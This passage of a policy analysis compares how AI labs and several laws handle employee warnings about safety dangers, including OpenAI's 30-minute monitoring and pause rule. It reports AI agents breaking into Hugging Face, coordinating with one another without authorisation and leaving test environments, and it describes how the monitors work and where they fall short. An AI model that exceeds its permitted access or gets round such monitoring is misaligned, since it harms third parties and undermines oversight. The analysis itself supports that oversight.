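| Who handles it | An investigating team chosen for the case | Compliance, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or another recipient the reporter chooses |
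| Deadline | Reply in two business days, update in 30 days | None | None, but a promise to investigate "promptly" |
| What the reporter learns | The outcome, within legal and privacy limits | That the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" | No commitment in the scaling policy |

Both companies promise not to retaliate against people who report honestly. OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, even if they are wrong about the danger. Neither company's published rules include a right of appeal or a default action if nobody decides in time.

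Anthropic goes further than OpenAI in two ways. If a report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient will be a board member. Anthropic also promises that no non-disparagement agreement will stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI's staff can report to any government authority without telling the company first, but it still forbids them to reveal trade secrets in other ways.

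However, employees can only use Anthropic's channel to report breaches of commitments the company has made. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Once a company drops a pledge, employees can't report it for breaking that pledge.

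Most other labs publish less. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. AIWI's December 2025 account adds Mistral to the companies that had published nothing or only fragments. Some of these companies have public codes of conduct that tell staff where to take complaints. By July 2026, the institute was still urging DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to set up and publicise a policy.

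Google has not published its whistleblowing policy, but it described the policy in a survey of AI companies, Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reports the outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, employees may take the matter to company leaders or outside regulators. On paper, this is the strongest promise any of the surveyed labs described.

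Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google zero out of ten for acknowledging reports within seven days and two for reporting back within three months. The institute's graders may have wanted to see Google's deadlines in a document. An employee deciding whether to report a concern would also find it hard to rely on deadlines that appear in a survey answer but not in the code of conduct. All eight companies in the analysis, including Google, scored zero for offering an appeal and for measuring how well their systems work.

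### What happens to the reports

No lab appears to have published regular figures on how many reports its channels receive or what follows from them. AIWI's *AI Companies* compares OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and lists "No" for all six on publishing outcomes. Anthropic once informally shared some figures on the use of its system during a review with METR, and it has committed to monitoring the system and having it reviewed. AIWI says Anthropic would be the first AI company to publish such results if it did so.

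There also seems to be no public example of a safety concern that went through one of these formal channels and changed a decision. Such examples may well exist, since a lab has little reason to publicise a danger it has quietly fixed. But without them, an employee who suspects that reporting is futile has no evidence to the contrary. A lab could publish three or four anonymised cases a year without revealing secrets, and it would help if one were a case where the lab declined to act and explained why.

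The public record consists mostly of conflicts. The Future of Life Institute reports that Alibaba acted on an employee's allegation of sexual assault in 2021 only after her post spread across the company's intranet, and that earlier complaints had gone unanswered. Alibaba dismissed the manager she accused and later dismissed her, claiming that she had spread false information. The case shows how a company can act on a complaint because of publicity and still punish the person who made it, although this complaint had nothing to do with dangerous models.

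Meta shows how little a written policy can reveal. Its average score for provisions specific to AI safety rose from zero in the institute's 2025 analysis to eight out of ten in July 2026. Some of the rise may reflect better disclosure, because Meta answered the survey for the later index but not the earlier one. During the same period, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had written a critical memoir. Under an arbitrator's order, she could be fined $50,000 each time she breaks it. A Meta engineer deciding whether to raise a concern may give that case more weight than the policy.

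The institute found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but this is hard to interpret. A company may have few leaks because it deals with problems internally, which is why the institute regards a low number as a sign of good practice, or because its staff are too frightened to speak.

As a more direct test, the institute recommends an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But a lab could meet this standard while its staff still expect no answer, as many staff in the English health service do even though they feel safe raising concerns.

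### Thirty minutes to rule out a danger

OpenAI adopted a much stricter rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the rule does not apply to warnings from staff. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI posted on 18 August 2026, describes the rule, as does the company's technical report on the incident.

The rule works as follows:

1. Software watches a model while it works. Simple detectors run continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
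2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces something of concern.
3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
4. If those teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

When it announced the rule, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it required monitoring during all tool use. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. That is a lot of computing power for a safeguard, which suggests that the company takes this one seriously.

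The important change in the new rule is that people who want a test to continue after a severe alert have to show that nothing is wrong. If the evidence is unclear, the test stops. On 27 June, the test continued because the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have had to make a case for doing so.

Whether a lab pauses tests when the evidence is unclear can affect how many real problems it stops. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a lab gets 100 severe alerts in a year, five of them real. Within half an hour, responders confirm two of the real ones and show that 70 of the others are false. They can't settle the remaining 28, of which three are real. If tests continue when responders are unsure, the lab stops two of the five real problems. If tests pause, it stops all five but also pauses 25 tests unnecessarily. That is about eight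 unnecessary pauses for each extra problem stopped, which is worthwhile if the problem is a break-in at another company, but not if it would only waste an afternoon.

People still have to carry out the pause, but OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond. The word "conclusively" is also a weakness, because a team with a release in three weeks may decide too quickly that an alert is false. OpenAI could guard against this by recording who cleared each alert and why, then having someone from another team re-examine a random sample.

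It's also unclear whether the 30-minute rule would have applied on 27 June. A network security tool raised the alert that day, whereas OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning. Even if the rule had applied, the responders might have declared the alert harmless, since they knew it came from a hacking test.

### The same danger, noticed by a person

OpenAI is adding a misalignment escalation protocol to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. It's developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will specify which teams must take part, and who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

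This would address much of what went wrong in May and June, because the list would cover agents writing to one another and responders would know which other specialists to call.

But OpenAI promises less when a person notices the problem. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment. If a monitor raises a severe alert, the teams have half an hour from the page to rule out a danger or stop the test. If an engineer sees the same thing and posts about it, the published protocol is to ensure that what employees detect "is triaged and escalated appropriately". It sets no time limit and doesn't require a pause if nobody can settle the question.

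There are reasons to treat monitors and employees differently. A monitor applies the same standard every time, while people's standards vary, and OpenAI can adjust a monitor that raises too many false alarms. An engineer could also use a pause to hold up a rival's project, and some staff would hesitate to wake three teams over something they only half understood.

These are good reasons to limit which staff reports trigger the deadline, but not to exclude staff altogether. An employee who has seen one of the listed behaviours could page the same teams and attach the record that shows it. The teams would then have 30 minutes to rule out a danger, as they do after a monitor's alert. A vaguer worry would get an ordinary first look. Employees might also notice something the monitors were not designed to detect, as nurses and families do when a patient's score looks normal.

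### California's monthly updates

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the most detailed American law on warnings inside AI labs. It took effect in January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, says the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

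One of these requirements is to provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken to the person who made the report, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. The company therefore cannot lawfully leave such a report unanswered, which is an improvement on most company policies.

The law covers only some employees and some concerns. Its channel is for employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many people who come across a danger by accident. Someone in accounts payable who wonders why a contractor has access to everything would probably not qualify, and neither would an engineer who, while repairing a slow program, happens to see a model open a forbidden website.

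The report must also concern a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and four odd runs in 300 fall far short of that.

A company may go beyond these limits. AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict which employees can use its anonymous channel for concerns under SB 53, and took this as a sign that OpenAI treats everyone as covered. AIWI also found that the policy doesn't commit to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a yearly notice of employees' rights, all of which SB 53 requires. OpenAI must still meet these requirements, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect a monthly update.

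Monthly updates keep a case from being forgotten, but the act sets no deadline for resolving it. A company could report every month that the matter was still under review, and the activity that prompted the warning could continue in the meantime.

An older California law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a violation of a law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, 2025). It helps an engineer who has seen a crime, but a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. The law also doesn't require the company to reply to the report.

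SB 53 should eventually provide some of the missing figures. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of reports from covered employees. The summaries will probably give a better count of reports made to the state than of those that stay inside the companies.

### Seven days and three months in Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 comes closest to a general right to an answer. Organisations with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The directive defines feedback as information about what the organisation has done or plans to do and why, so telling someone only that their report was looked into is not enough.

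If an employee has reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline, the law can protect that employee for going public. OpenAI explains this in an appendix to its policy, which applies in EU countries where it has 50 or more employees. A company that ignores a report therefore risks having it made public. This gives managers a reason to respond on time, though it doesn't stop a dangerous test.

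The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields rather than dangers in general. From August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the act. An employee who thinks a lab has hidden a serious incident from regulators could use this protection, but someone with an unexplained test result would first need to connect the result to a legal duty.

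The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR (2026). One of the code's examples of a healthy risk culture is telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance by publishing it. Google and xAI had signed the chapter but had not published their policies when AIWI checked in January 2026.

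The directive is also of limited use to the people most likely to see a frontier model misbehave, since many of them work in California. A global lab could apply the seven-day and three-month limits to all its staff, which would let it use a single procedure.

### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, mainly covers what companies tell the state. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. It doesn't create an internal channel like California's or require a company to answer its own staff.

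The 72-hour limit still depends on those staff. A company can't determine that an incident has occurred until someone looks, so the 72 hours don't start if nobody investigates a warning. Regulators who want early reports therefore have a strong reason to care whether labs answer their employees.

Federal law gives employees a reason to bypass their employer. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so telling a manager isn't enough. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

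That figure may overstate the danger of internal reporting. Most people report internally first, and AIWI says 75% of whistleblowers in successful SEC cases in 2021 did so. People who report internally would therefore make up most of the retaliation cases even if doing so carried no extra risk. An employer also can't easily punish someone for reporting to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report. Still, the law discourages internal reports, which could let a company fix a problem early.

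The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would close part of this gap by protecting people who report AI dangers inside the company as well as to the government. The Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues for the bill. Congress had not passed it when AIWI reviewed the law in January 2026. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. If the bill passes, employees who speak up will be better protected but will still have no right to a reply.

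### Diplomats and nuclear engineers

Two American agencies have been required for much longer to answer staff who think their superiors are making a mistake. Neither requires the employee to accuse anyone of misconduct.

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for diplomats who disagree with foreign policy. A message goes to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff. Under the department's rules, that office acknowledges it within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules also forbid retaliation.

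In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the American embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that Afghanistan's government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the State Department to speed up evacuation plans. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later testified that he had read the message and replied, and that some of what the staff proposed was already under way. Kabul fell on 15 August, about a month after the message. The channel worked by the usual measures, because the warning reached Blinken within days and received an answer, but it is much less clear that the warning changed what the department did.

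Hannah Gurman's history *The Dissent Papers* (2012) argues that the State Department's Dissent Channel did more to contain dissent than to influence policy. It gave unhappy diplomats an alternative to writing to a newspaper. A lab's leaders could also use a reporting channel to contain dissent, even while meeting every deadline for a response.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, has a procedure that suits technical disputes better. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel that had no part in the original decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest a panel member. A senior manager decides in writing, and the employee can appeal to a higher official.

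The panel has to study the disputed question, whereas OpenAI's Compliance team may stop once it knows that the right people are deciding. Because the employee suggests a panel member, it is also harder for managers to pick only reviewers who agree with them. Such a panel would suit the two employees who thought that OpenAI's tests lacked proper monitoring, because they had a specific claim that managers had already rejected.

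But to use the process, the employee has to describe the agency's current position, explain what is wrong with it and assess what could happen if the agency doesn't change it. Someone who has only noticed something strange probably can't do this, though an engineer with twenty years' experience of reactor pumps can.

### Do formal channels miss the worry in the chat?

The present rules mostly reserve formal channels for misconduct and leave half-formed technical worries in the chat program where somebody first mentioned them. The researcher's four odd runs don't show that anyone broke Anthropic's scaling policy, a European law or a California one. They also aren't a disagreement with an established position, since nobody at the lab has taken one. Only OpenAI's definition of an AI safety concern is clearly broad enough to include them, and OpenAI prefers that staff discuss such things during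 normal work.

That preference is reasonable, because the people in the channel have the context to judge a concern. A formal process could also make them more guarded. If an engineer knows that a post will open a numbered case, and that a court might order the company to hand over the record, they may consult a lawyer before posting or not post at all.

The problem raised in the objection comes from what people must do before they can use a policy, not from the policy's formality. Martha's Rule is as formal as any of these policies, yet a nurse or a parent can use it without accusing anyone or knowing what is wrong. OpenAI's pause rule is also formal, and it was designed for cases in which nobody yet knows what is happening. Most company channels can't take the researcher's post until someone turns it into an allegation.

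A lab could let anyone mark a chat message as a safety concern and require a reply by a deadline, while the people who understand the model keep discussing the concern in the chat. OpenAI already aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. It could use the same two-day limit and 30-day update for AI safety concerns without writing a new procedure.

This wouldn't help with a worry that people hesitate to put in writing. At some labs, they could now raise it in conversation with an outside evaluator who works with the company for months at a time. By mid-2026, METR was running a pilot at OpenAI to assess certain risks regularly, including loss of control, according to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute. Evaluators can learn useful things from staff, as METR's investigators did when OpenAI researchers told them about the earlier message boards.

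An outside evaluator doesn't set the researcher's pay, and can ask a naive question without embarrassment. But evaluators may not have the power to stop a danger they hear about, and they are not always free to publish what they learn. OpenAI told the institute that it would need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from the period before a release. Anthropic promises more freedom to the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who must have no financial interest in the company. Apart from confidential information, they may publish any concern about the report or about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

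Staff also need to know that they are allowed to talk to evaluators. OpenAI's promise about outside reporting covers government authorities, and METR isn't one, so a cautious engineer might worry that describing an unreleased model to an evaluator would break a confidentiality agreement. The company could remove that doubt by telling all staff in writing that they may speak to its evaluators about anything they have seen. It could also let evaluators mark a concern for an employee without naming them, and apply the same two-day deadline.
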